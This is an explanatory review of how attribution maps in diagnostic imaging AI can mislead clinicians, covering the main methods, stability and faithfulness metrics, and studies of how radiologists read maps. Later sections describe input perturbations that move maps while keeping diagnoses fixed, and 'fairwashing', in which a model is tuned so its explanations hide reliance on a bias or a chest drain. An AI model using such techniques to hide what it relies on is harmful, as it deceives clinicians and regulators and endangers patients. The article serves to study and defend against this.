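# Misleading attribution maps in AI-assisted medical diagnosis: how they arise, how to test for them and what standard to hold them to

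## Attribution maps and how they can mislead

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, shows how much each part of a medical image contributed to the output of a diagnostic AI system. It is usually laid over the image, and warm colours over a patch of lung mean that the patch contributed heavily to the output. When the input is a table of laboratory values and vital signs, the equivalent is a score beside each value. Developers add these displays because most such systems output a diagnosis without reasons, and a doctor who can see what the diagnosis is based on may catch a mistake. But the display can also be wrong, and it can become wrong without any change in the diagnosis.

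Very small changes to the pixels of a chest X-ray can move its attribution map to the wrong place while barely changing the network's prediction. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* by altering real radiographs so that the map would mark the top right corner. In one example, a neural network gives two X-rays that look identical a probability of about 58% for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The map for one marks the lung, while the map for the other marks a square in the corner, where there is no lung. A clinician who saw only the second map might reject a sound result. If the map marked a more plausible area, the clinician might look for disease in the wrong part of the chest.

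### Scores, thresholds and diagnoses

The systems in question are classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, a class being a possible answer such as "malignant". Where only one answer can be right, the system picks the class with the highest score, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write as

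$$\text{class}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{c}\, S_c(x).$$

A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so the network computes a separate score between 0 and 1 for each finding, and the system reports any finding whose score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the system reports a score of 0.58 for atelectasis as "atelectasis present". Displays often print the score as a percentage, which makes it look like the patient's chance of having the disease. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two usually do not match.

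A prediction-preserving change is a small change to the input that alters the attribution map but leaves the model's diagnosis the same. If the diagnosis is a label set by a threshold, the score can still change. A fall from 0.58 to 0.51 that doesn't cross the threshold leaves the label the same, though a clinician who sees the percentage may well notice. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) requires only that the label stay the same. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) keeps the network's whole output approximately constant, which makes the change harder to achieve and harder to notice. Anyone who reports a test for such changes ought to state whether the score had to stay constant or only the label.

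### How the main methods make a map

The simplest map is the gradient of the score with respect to the image:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This measures sensitivity at one image, which is not quite the same as importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that has a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as $x$ goes on to 2. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the input gets no credit even though it caused the entire change in the output.

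Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", often an all-black image. The method fades from the baseline to the real image and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(z_t)\, dt, \qquad z_t = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x.$$

Here $i$ indexes a pixel, $z_t$ is the image a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the real one, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the network's output $F$ with respect to that pixel. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Evaluating the network 20 to 300 times is enough to approximate the integral.

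But somebody has to choose the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through a model that multiplies its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Neither result is an error, because each compares the input with a different baseline. The choice can matter a good deal in medical images. If the baseline is all black, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so it scores zero however the network uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so the map could leave a pneumothorax (air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall) almost unmarked even if the network had detected it properly.

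SmoothGrad deals with a different defect. Gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a person, and the resulting maps are speckled. The method adds random noise to the image $n$ times, makes a gradient map of each noisy copy, and averages them:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. On everyday photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no true map to compare with.

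Grad-CAM, which *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, lists among the most common methods, works deeper inside the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images before newer architectures joined it, converts the picture into a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive part:

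$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

In the example networks in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the grid is 14 by 14. Software then stretches those 196 cells over the full image, so the maps look like soft blobs and a small nodule can share a cell with healthy tissue. Because the map keeps only the positive part, tissue that counted against the diagnosis looks the same as tissue that did not count at all.

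For tables of clinical values the usual choice is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With $F$ now the set of all input values and $f(S)$ the model's expected output when only the values in $S$ are known, the contribution of value $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

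The formula amounts to revealing the patient's values one at a time, noting how far each moves the prediction, and averaging over every possible order. Suppose a model's average predicted risk of sepsis is 10%. Given only this patient's lactate, it would output 20%; given only the blood pressure, 14%; and given both, 40%. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 18. Blood pressure adds 4 or 20, so its share is 12. Together they account for the 30 points between the average prediction and this patient's. The number of subsets of values to evaluate doubles with each extra value, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 values, beyond which general-purpose software has to approximate. The software also has to fill in the values it treats as unknown, and if it draws them independently of one another,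 it can give the model combinations that no real patient could have.

Before a clinician sees the map, software converts its scores into colours. This requires choosing whether to colour negative scores differently or drop the sign, and where to cap extreme scores. Smilkov and colleagues found that without a cap at about the 99th percentile, a few outlying pixels can leave the rest of the map nearly black. Two maps with similar scores can therefore look different, so it makes sense to compare maps as clinicians will see them.

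### Same diagnosis, changed map

If someone alters an input slightly and runs the system again, the diagnosis may or may not change, and so may the map.

| | Map stays the same | Map changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis stays the same** | What a clinician expects after a trivial alteration | Same diagnosis, changed map |
| **Diagnosis changes** | Changed diagnosis, same map | The map moves along with the diagnosis |

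The opening case is a "same diagnosis, changed map" failure. A check that compares only the diagnoses before and after will miss it, and Ghorbani and colleagues point out that this may make deliberate attacks of this kind especially hard to detect. In their example, a model correctly classifies a pathology image as malignant. It gives a visually indistinguishable copy the same label, but the map highlights a different section. A doctor who uses that map to decide where to take a biopsy could sample the wrong place even though the label is correct.

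The opposite failure is "changed diagnosis, same map". Zhang and colleagues altered one radiograph imperceptibly, and the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2% while the maps changed little. Comparing the two diagnoses would reveal the problem, but a clinician who has only the altered image can't make that comparison and may be reassured about a wrong diagnosis by a sensible-looking map.

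An attribution map is misleading if it would lead a clinician to a false belief about the patient or about what the model relied on. A map that moves after an alteration is not necessarily misleading, because the alteration may have changed what the model relies on, for example from one of two collapsed patches of lung to the other, without changing the final score. Measuring how far the map has moved therefore cannot show whether it is misleading.

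### Stability, faithfulness and localisation

Stability is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly and the diagnosis stays the same. Faithfulness is how well the map shows what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, requires an explanation to identify every image region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Localisation is how well the map's strongest region matches the area experts marked as diseased. Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways to score it. The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest pixel falls inside the experts' outline, and intersection over union divides the area that the map and outline share by the total area they cover.

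A map can have some of these properties and lack others. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that some networks for detecting pneumothorax relied on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A map that marks the drain for such a network localises badly, but it is faithful, and it is useful because it exposes the fault. If a different method, applied to the same network and image, marks the leaked air, its map localises very well but is unfaithful. A radiologist who compares this second map with their own reading will approve a network that may well miss untreated patients, who have no drain. The review describes this as arguably the more worrying case, since nothing in the picture distinguishes the map from a faithful one.

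Stability does not guarantee either of the other properties. Software that painted the same oval over every patient's lungs would produce a perfectly stable map that contained no information about the network. Conversely, gradient maps for two nearly identical images can differ sharply even when each gives the network's local slope exactly. Whether those maps count as faithful depends on whether the reader wants the slope at a point or an explanation of what the diagnosis is based on, and a clinician presumably wants the explanation.

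The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the definitions in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found that different authors call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. "Sensitivity" is used even less consistently. Subhash and colleagues use it for an explanation's tendency to change with the input, which is mostly undesirable. Zhang and colleagues use it for the map's tendency to change when the prediction does, which is desirable, and they call stability "robustness". Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the rule that if changing one input alone changes the output, that input must receive some credit. Someone reading a vendor's claim that its maps are "robust" should ask for the formula used to measure robustness.

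### Measuring how far a map has moved

SSIM, the structural similarity index, scores how alike two images look by comparing brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows across them. Identical images score 1. Zhang and colleagues describe maps with an average SSIM of 0.76 or more as similar, and maps at 0.51 or less as dramatically different, though these figures are a rough guide and not universal cut-offs. Two maps that are dark nearly everywhere can score well above zero even when their bright spots lie in different places, because they agree over most of their area.

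The overlap of the top $k$ pixels ignores the dark area because it counts only how many of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in each map appear in both. Ghorbani and colleagues use $k = 1000$ for photographs. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1000 by chance. The measure is very sensitive to position. If a thin bright line moves sideways by a few pixels, the overlap can drop to zero, although the map would look the same to a clinician.

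Rank correlation (Spearman's, in this literature) ranks the pixels in each of two maps by importance and compares the rankings. It gives 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) justifies the measure on the grounds that such explanations are mainly used to rank the parts of the input. However, every pixel counts equally, so reordering thousands of unimportant pixels can lower the correlation even if the bright region stays in place. Different methods also produce different rankings. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods over four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A stability test therefore has to compare maps from the same method before and after the change.

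Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two maps, treating each as a fixed amount of importance spread over the pixels. It measures how far each map lies from the average of the two. Identical maps give 0, and maps with no marked pixel in common give the maximum, which is 1 on the usual scale. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the predictions as well as the maps, to compare changes in the two. The divergence does not measure distance across the image, so once two bright spots no longer overlap, it is the same whether the second is just beside the first or in the opposite lung.

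## What clinicians use the map for and what could corrupt it

How much a shift in the map's highlighted area matters depends on what the clinician uses the map for. A shift of two centimetres matters a great deal to someone about to take a biopsy, but makes no difference to someone who only wants to know which lung a result came from. An assessment should therefore start by stating in writing who opens the map, whether they have already formed an opinion, which decision the map may affect, and what they should do if it conflicts with their opinion. For software that detects pneumothorax, the statement might be: "The radiologist reads the X-ray and notes an opinion, then opens the map to see whether it marks the air they found. Nobody uses the map to decide where to insert a chest drain." The statement has to match what clinicians do in practice, which may not be what the manufacturer intended.

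### How clinicians read maps

Most of the evidence on how clinicians use attribution maps comes from experiments rather than hospital work. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI, 37 of which used attribution methods. The median study had 10 clinicians. Only one study used maps in live clinical work, and its 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses.

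The best record of the order in which radiologists view an AI's outputs comes from mammography. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, logged the clicks of 92 radiologists who each read 15 examinations. The software hid the AI's suggestion and the heat map behind separate buttons. Where a heat map was available, the radiologists opened it in 83% of cases and kept it open for an average of 13% of the reading time, or roughly ten seconds. They opened the map first and the suggestion second in 52% of readings, and did the reverse in only 9%. So in about half the readings, the map could show radiologists where to look but couldn't yet help them check the AI's result, because they hadn't seen it. Some of the radiologists could also open a bar chart of numerical factors, such as the shape of a mass and the patient's age, but they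 looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

The test was somewhat artificial, because a senior radiologist had drawn the maps by hand, the researchers had made up the AI's suggestions, and 71% of participants had never used such a tool.

Experienced users describe a more cautious routine. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used chest X-ray AI for four years and now use it daily. Several said that they read the X-ray and form a preliminary diagnosis before opening the AI's output, then return to the X-ray to compare. This may not conflict with the mammography study, whose click log cannot show whether a radiologist studied the image before opening the map. But interviews record only what people say they do, and one answer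 suggests a risk even in the cautious routine: "If it flags the same area which I'm concerned about, then we're done." If the map marks somewhere else, this radiologist investigates that spot. Stopping when the map agrees is probably more dangerous than taking a second look when it doesn't, because nobody then rechecks the areas that the map did not mark.

Readers also tend to learn the wrong meaning for the colours. In the mammography study, red stood for a high probability of malignant tissue. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) likewise told radiologists that the scale from blue to red showed the probability of abnormality. But their software made the maps by hiding one small block of a lung scan at a time and recording how much the malignancy score changed. That change measures the block's influence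 on the score, which can be large even where the block shows a healthy blood vessel.

In that study, 36 radiologists described the marked areas on 20 lung cancer screening scans. They agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of 41 areas, or 12%. The figure probably counts only areas with near-unanimous agreement, since average agreement ranged from 50% to 72% depending on the group of scans. The radiologists also labelled a single slice of each scan, and a vessel cut crosswise can look like a nodule until the reader scrolls to the next slice. More worryingly, most radiologists called the marked area a nodule in each of three benign scans that the network had wrongly classified as malignant. They also used suspicious terms such as "lobulated" more often for these scans than for the benign scans that the network had classified correctly, so the map gave them little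 reason to reject the wrong result.

Maps can also make clinicians distrust an accurate model. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that detects a group of inherited muscle disorders on MRI with about 95% accuracy. Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, reviewed five of its maps. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it. The group was small, but its reaction suggests that developers have a commercial reason to make maps look convincing.

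### Which devices show a map

Some imaging AI gives clinicians no map that could be corrupted. The FDA (2020), which regulates medical devices in the US, defines triage software as a product that notifies clinicians of urgent scans and does not mark or highlight any location in the original image. The legal reference site FindLaw gives the same definition in a version current as of January 2025, and the FDA's product listing adds that these devices provide no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. By contrast, the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers products meant to direct attention to parts of an image. These products are used to find breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays.

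But some products mark the image with a box or outline that is not an attribution map. The network learned where to place it from examples that experts had marked. Its position is part of the result, so a test that compares full results before and after a change will catch a box that moves. An attribution map instead comes from a further calculation on a network that may output no location at all. Either can appear as a coloured overlay, so a buyer has to ask which one the product shows. Heat maps of some kind are in daily use. The radiologists in Thailand named them, along with confidence levels, as the most essential features of their systems.

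Multimodal models, which take both images and text, can give a written reason instead of a map. AI developers interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong proposed short texts resembling radiology reports, such as one that describes a haziness in the right lung and explains why it suggests pneumonia. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a trade press article, notes that some users may prefer structured text, and that a simple task such as measuring an aneurysm may need only a box or an outline. A radiologist can check a named finding against the X-ray, which is an advantage over a patch of colour. But the written reason is also an output of the model, and it can sound right without describing what the diagnosis depended on. Measures such as SSIM do not apply to it because it has no pixel scores.

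### Uses and harms

Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) write in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* that explanations are usually meant to help users decide whether to accept or reject a prediction before they act on it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a narrower use, in which the reader judges from the map whether the result came from the appropriate part of a limb X-ray. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists compared 912 images with their Grad-CAM maps to check whether the marked areas were tumour, whether the map had missed anything of concern and whether it marked irrelevant features. Ghorbani and colleagues had another use in mind in their pathology example, which was choosing a biopsy site.

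The table assumes that the diagnosis is right and only the map misleads.

| Use | What the clinician concludes from the map | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a finding | "The marked area looks healthy, so this is a false alarm" | The clinician dismisses real disease, and treatment comes late |
| Choosing a biopsy site | "The marked area is the place to sample" | The needle takes healthy tissue, and a negative result seems to refute a correct diagnosis of cancer |
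| Looking for a second lesion | "Nothing else is marked, so there is nothing else" | A second tumour goes unnoticed, or a mark on healthy tissue leads to needless tests |
| Spotting reliance on an irrelevant cue | "The model used the lung and not the chest drain" | A faulty model stays in use and misses disease in later patients; a false mark on the drain could instead lead the hospital to drop a sound model |

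Even an uncorrupted attribution map is unsuitable for two of these uses. It can't be relied on to show every nodule, because a network that detects one may reach a high score without using a second, and a faithful map will then leave the second one dark. A map can also be too coarse to guide a biopsy. A Grad-CAM grid of 14 by 14 cells laid over a chest X-ray 35 cm wide has cells 2.5 cm across, which is larger than many nodules. The written statement should rule out both uses unless the manufacturer has separate evidence for them, and the hospital should expect some clinicians to try them anyway.

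### Tampering with the image

An X-ray usually travels from the scanner to the hospital's image archive, and from there to the AI software. Anyone who can change the file on the way could try to alter the attribution map without changing the diagnosis. That includes archive administrators, suppliers with remote access and intruders on the hospital network. To move the map to a chosen place, the attacker would normally need a copy of the AI model, or a close substitute, and would have to know which method makes the map. If the system saves the map as a separate picture, it may be easier to edit that picture instead of the X-ray, which would require access to the archive but no knowledge of the model.

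The attacker's motive is less obvious. A person who can rewrite medical images could do more damage by hiding a tumour or swapping two patients' scans, and a clinic hoping to bill for unnecessary treatment would want to change the diagnosis, not the map. Altering only the map makes sense mainly for someone who wants to avoid detection, because an audit of diagnoses would find nothing wrong. Such an attacker might want doctors to overrule a correct result for one patient, or to lose confidence in a competitor's product. These motives seem narrow, though the harm to an individual patient could be serious. A digital signature added at the scanner would reveal later changes to the X-ray.

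Ghorbani and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues altered images in laboratory demonstrations, not in clinical incidents. A real incident would be hard to recognise, especially if the hospital had not kept its maps for comparison. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

### Ordinary degradation

Ordinary degradation of the input can corrupt a map without an attacker. A patient may move, a technician may use a lower dose that leaves more noise in the image, or the archive may compress its files to save space. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a 2026 review, describes the problem in electrocardiograms, where the map marks stretches of the heart's electrical trace. Background noise or a slight movement of an electrode lead can shift the map drastically while the prediction stays the same. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical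 imaging*, another 2026 review, warns that maps can be sensitive to preprocessing, such as resizing and rescaling an image before the network receives it.

When degradation shifts a map, nobody chooses which area it highlights, so it may highlight an absurd one that a clinician will ignore. But a hospital produces thousands of images, and some of the shifted maps will highlight a plausible area. If a hospital changes its compression settings or a supplier updates the resizing step, the maps could also shift for every patient from that day on. Degradation is therefore the most likely way for a hospital to encounter corrupted maps, although how far the maps move has to be measured for each system.

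### A model tuned by its maker

The maker of a system can also corrupt the map by changing the model rather than the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who discovers that a model for predicting income relies on race. Instead of removing the bias, the developer trains the model further until its explanations no longer show it. Similarly, the maker of a pneumothorax detector that relies on the chest drain could tune the detector until its map marks the lung, even though it still relies on the drain.

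The tuning adds a second goal to ordinary training. With $w$ for the network's weights, it minimises

$$L(w) = L_C(w) + \lambda L_F(w), \qquad L_F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{P}\,\lVert h_i(w) - m\rVert^2.$$

Here $L_C$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $h_i$ is the map for training image $i$, $P$ is the number of values in a map, and $m$ is the map the developer wants everyone to see. $\lambda$ sets how much matching $m$ counts relative to answering correctly. This version pushes every map towards one fixed region. Other versions suppress the pixels that originally scored highest or swap the maps for two objects.

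Heo and colleagues tried this on three standard networks for classifying photographs. Tuning made Grad-CAM mark the border of the picture, whatever the picture showed, in 82% to 97% of 10,000 test photographs, depending on the network. Tuning to suppress the highest-scoring pixels worked in 96% or more. The share of photographs for which the network's top answer was right fell by only around 2 percentage points. Swapping the elephant's map with the fire engine's when both were in the same picture was harder, and almost never worked on one of the networks.

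In one tuned network, the map had become false although the network was working much as before. The researchers tested whether the tuning had changed what the network relied on, which would have made the new map true. They disturbed pixels in the order each map ranked them and measured the effect on the network's output. The original map still identified the pixels that mattered, while those that the new map ranked highest mattered less than random ones.

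The deception was also hard to detect. Adding noise to the weights did not expose it. Comparing two kinds of map helped in some cases. One network, tuned to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps, did so for 97% of photographs, but its maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score back through the layers, were misleading for under 1%. But tuning the same network against relevance propagation also made its gradient maps misleading, for 81% of photographs. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and making its maps convincingly misleading lowered accuracy by about 10 points, counting an answer as right if it was among the network's top five.

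Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that this weakness is general for several gradient-based methods. Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, so gender dominates. The bank then adds each applicant's tax, always 40% of income, and a new term to the score:

$$1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}).$$

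The term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient for income rises from 0.1 to 400.1 and the gradient for tax is −1000, which makes the 0.9 for gender look negligible. Clinical records contain similar duplicates, such as weight in both kilograms and pounds.

Images allow the same trick because real ones are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. Suppose an image has $D$ pixel values but real images vary in only $d$ independent ways. Training on real images fixes how the score changes in those $d$ directions and leaves the others free, yet the gradient covers all $D$. For any target map $t$, there is therefore a model that gives the same output as the original on every real image and whose map $\tilde h$ satisfies

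$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\big(\tilde h_j(x) - t_j(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D},$$

with map scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If images of 50,000 pixels varied in 500 ways, the average squared error would be at most 0.01. The proof assumes that real images do have this structure, which most researchers accept, and it does not guarantee that ordinary training will find such a model. In practice, Anders and colleagues came close. They tuned networks on three collections of small pictures, including handwritten digits and clothing, to produce maps in the shape of the number 42. The maps matched the target with an SSIM of about 0.8, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The outputs themselves also stayed nearly the same, so comparing the tuned model's answers with the original's would reveal very little.

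Neither group used medical images, and a map that shows "42" would be obviously fake. But chest X-rays all have much the same layout, so a single target covering the lungs could well look plausible on nearly all of them.

The maker already has the access and knowledge that an outside attacker would need to obtain, and it stands to gain approval, sales and the trust of radiologists who judge a model by its maps. A maker can also end up with misleading maps without committing fraud. If it tries several networks and map methods and keeps the combination that radiologists like best, it selects for reassuring maps, whether or not they are faithful. Every patient at every hospital that buys the product would get the same kind of misleading map. Heo and colleagues point out that a regulator could not discover the hidden bias without the original model or the training data, which the owner usually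 does not disclose.

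## Why the map can move while the diagnosis stays

An attribution map can also move when nobody has tampered with the model, and a model with only two inputs is enough to show why. Suppose an X-ray consists of two regions of lung, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how dense each one looks on a scale from 0 to 1. Collapsed lung looks dense. One collapsed region is enough for a diagnosis, so the model outputs the larger of the two values:

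$$g(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

If a patient has dense lung in both regions, with $x_1 = 1.00$ and $x_2 = 0.99$, the output is 1.00. A slight increase in $x_1$ would raise the output by the same amount, while a slight increase in $x_2$ would not change it, because $x_2$ would still be the smaller value. The gradient map is therefore (1, 0), with all the colour on the first region. If noise changes the values to 0.99 and 1.00, the output is still 1.00, but the map becomes (0, 1), with all the colour on the second region. This happens because each value changed by a hundredth, which is about 2.5 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

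Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) make the same jump. Between the baseline and (1.00, 0.99), the first region has the larger value at every step, so it gets all the attribution, and after the change the second region gets it all. The map jumps because $g$ has a kink where the two values tie. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients among the methods whose maps change continuously with the input, which holds for smooth functions but not for $g$.

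Shapley values hardly change. If an unknown region counts as 0, the first region contributes 1.00 when it is added before the second and 0.01 when it is added after, an average of 0.505. The second region contributes 0.99 when it is added before the first and nothing when it is added after, an average of 0.495.

| Method | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
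| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The stable map also has a weakness. A model that requires density in both regions, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, gives Shapley values of (0.495, 0.495) for the same patient, and on a screen its map would look identical to the first model's. But if a radiologist decided that one of the dense regions was an artefact, the diagnosis would still hold under the first model but not under the second.

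### Values and slopes

The output depends on the value of the function at the image, whereas a gradient map depends on its slope there. For a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$,

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta.$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. If $\delta$ is at right angles to the gradient, the first expression is zero and the output stays the same, to a first approximation, but the second expression can still be large.

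A rounded version of the two-region model makes this concrete:

$$g_\beta(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2}\right).$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the bend where the two values tie. With $\beta = 100$, the gradient map changes from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73) between the two inputs, while the output is exactly the same at both. Halfway between them, the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and the Hessian has 25 on its diagonal and −25 off it. The change in input is $\delta = (-0.01, 0.01)$, so $\nabla f\cdot\delta = 0$ and $H\delta = (-0.5, 0.5)$. The formula predicts no change in output and a shift of 0.5 in each score, close to the actual shift of 0.46.

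In a linear model the Hessian is zero, so the gradient map is the same for every patient. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient map is constant within each piece and jumps at the border between two pieces, as in the two-region model.

### Why many pixels make it worse

An image offers far more room for such changes than two regions do. One of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, so 50,175 independent directions lie at right angles to the gradient. Small changes to many pixels can also add up. Ghorbani and colleagues show this with a single unit, $S = q(w\cdot x)$, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a curved function $q$. When the image changes by $\delta$, each pixel's importance changes, as a proportion of what it was, by

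$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\, q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}.$$

Suppose each pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Then $w\cdot\delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Training usually limits the sum of the squared weights, but the sum of the absolute weights can still grow with the number of pixels. With 50,176 equal weights whose squares add up to 1, each weight is 1/224 and their sum is 224. Even if $\varepsilon$ is too small to see in any one pixel, the total therefore changes by $224\varepsilon$.

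A single unit explains only part of the problem, because the importance of every pixel changes by the same proportion, and a map that software has rescaled for display would look the same. The change to the image would also move the prediction, since it follows the unit's weights. The highlighted area can move only if the network has several units. The gradient map is then a blend of the patterns the units respond to, and altering the image can strengthen one pattern while weakening another.

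Ghorbani and colleagues proved that, in a simple two-layer network, the input change that moves the map most follows a single unit's pattern, while the change that raises the score fastest follows a mixture of all the units' patterns. The two directions therefore usually differ. After measuring the angle between them for 1,000 small photographs, the group concluded that a map's fragility can be unrelated to the prediction's fragility.

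They also found that photographs of 32 by 32 pixels were harder to attack than larger ones, which fits the argument about dimensions. But they used a different network for each size, so the number of pixels may not be the only reason.

### Searching for the change that moves the map most

Most changes to an image do not happen to hit a weak point, so Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the ones that do. In words, they looked for the alteration that changes the map most, provided that no pixel moves by more than a set amount and the network still gives the same label. In symbols,

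$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x).$$

$I(x)$ is the map for image $x$, and $D$ measures how much two maps differ. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one pixel.

The search takes 300 small steps. At each step, the program calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase $D$, moves the pixel slightly that way and pulls back any pixel whose change exceeds the budget. It then keeps the altered image with the largest $D$ among those that still have the original label. A ReLU network's slope is constant within each piece, so the search has no direction to follow. The researchers therefore ran the search on a smoothed copy of the network and then confirmed that the altered images also worked on the original network.

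They built three kinds of attack, which differ in $D$:

- The top-k attack lowers the importance of the $k$ pixels that originally scored highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of gravity as far as possible across the image.
- The targeted attack concentrates importance in an area that the attacker has chosen.

The main experiment used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, that a small network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. The maps came from gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. The attacks never changed the network's labels and did not significantly change its confidence. The top-k and mass-centre attacks disrupted the maps far more than random noise did, and the mass-centre attack made the more visible difference. Integrated gradients maps were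 the hardest to disrupt. The targeted attack has no average result because each picture needs its own target. In one example, it moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it, and the network still identified the truck.

Random noise also had a surprisingly large effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels at random, the top 1000 pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. But they also report that the noise left the overall shape of the maps much the same and mainly rearranged small pockets within it, so the low overlap doesn't by itself show that ordinary noise could send a clinician to the wrong part of an image.

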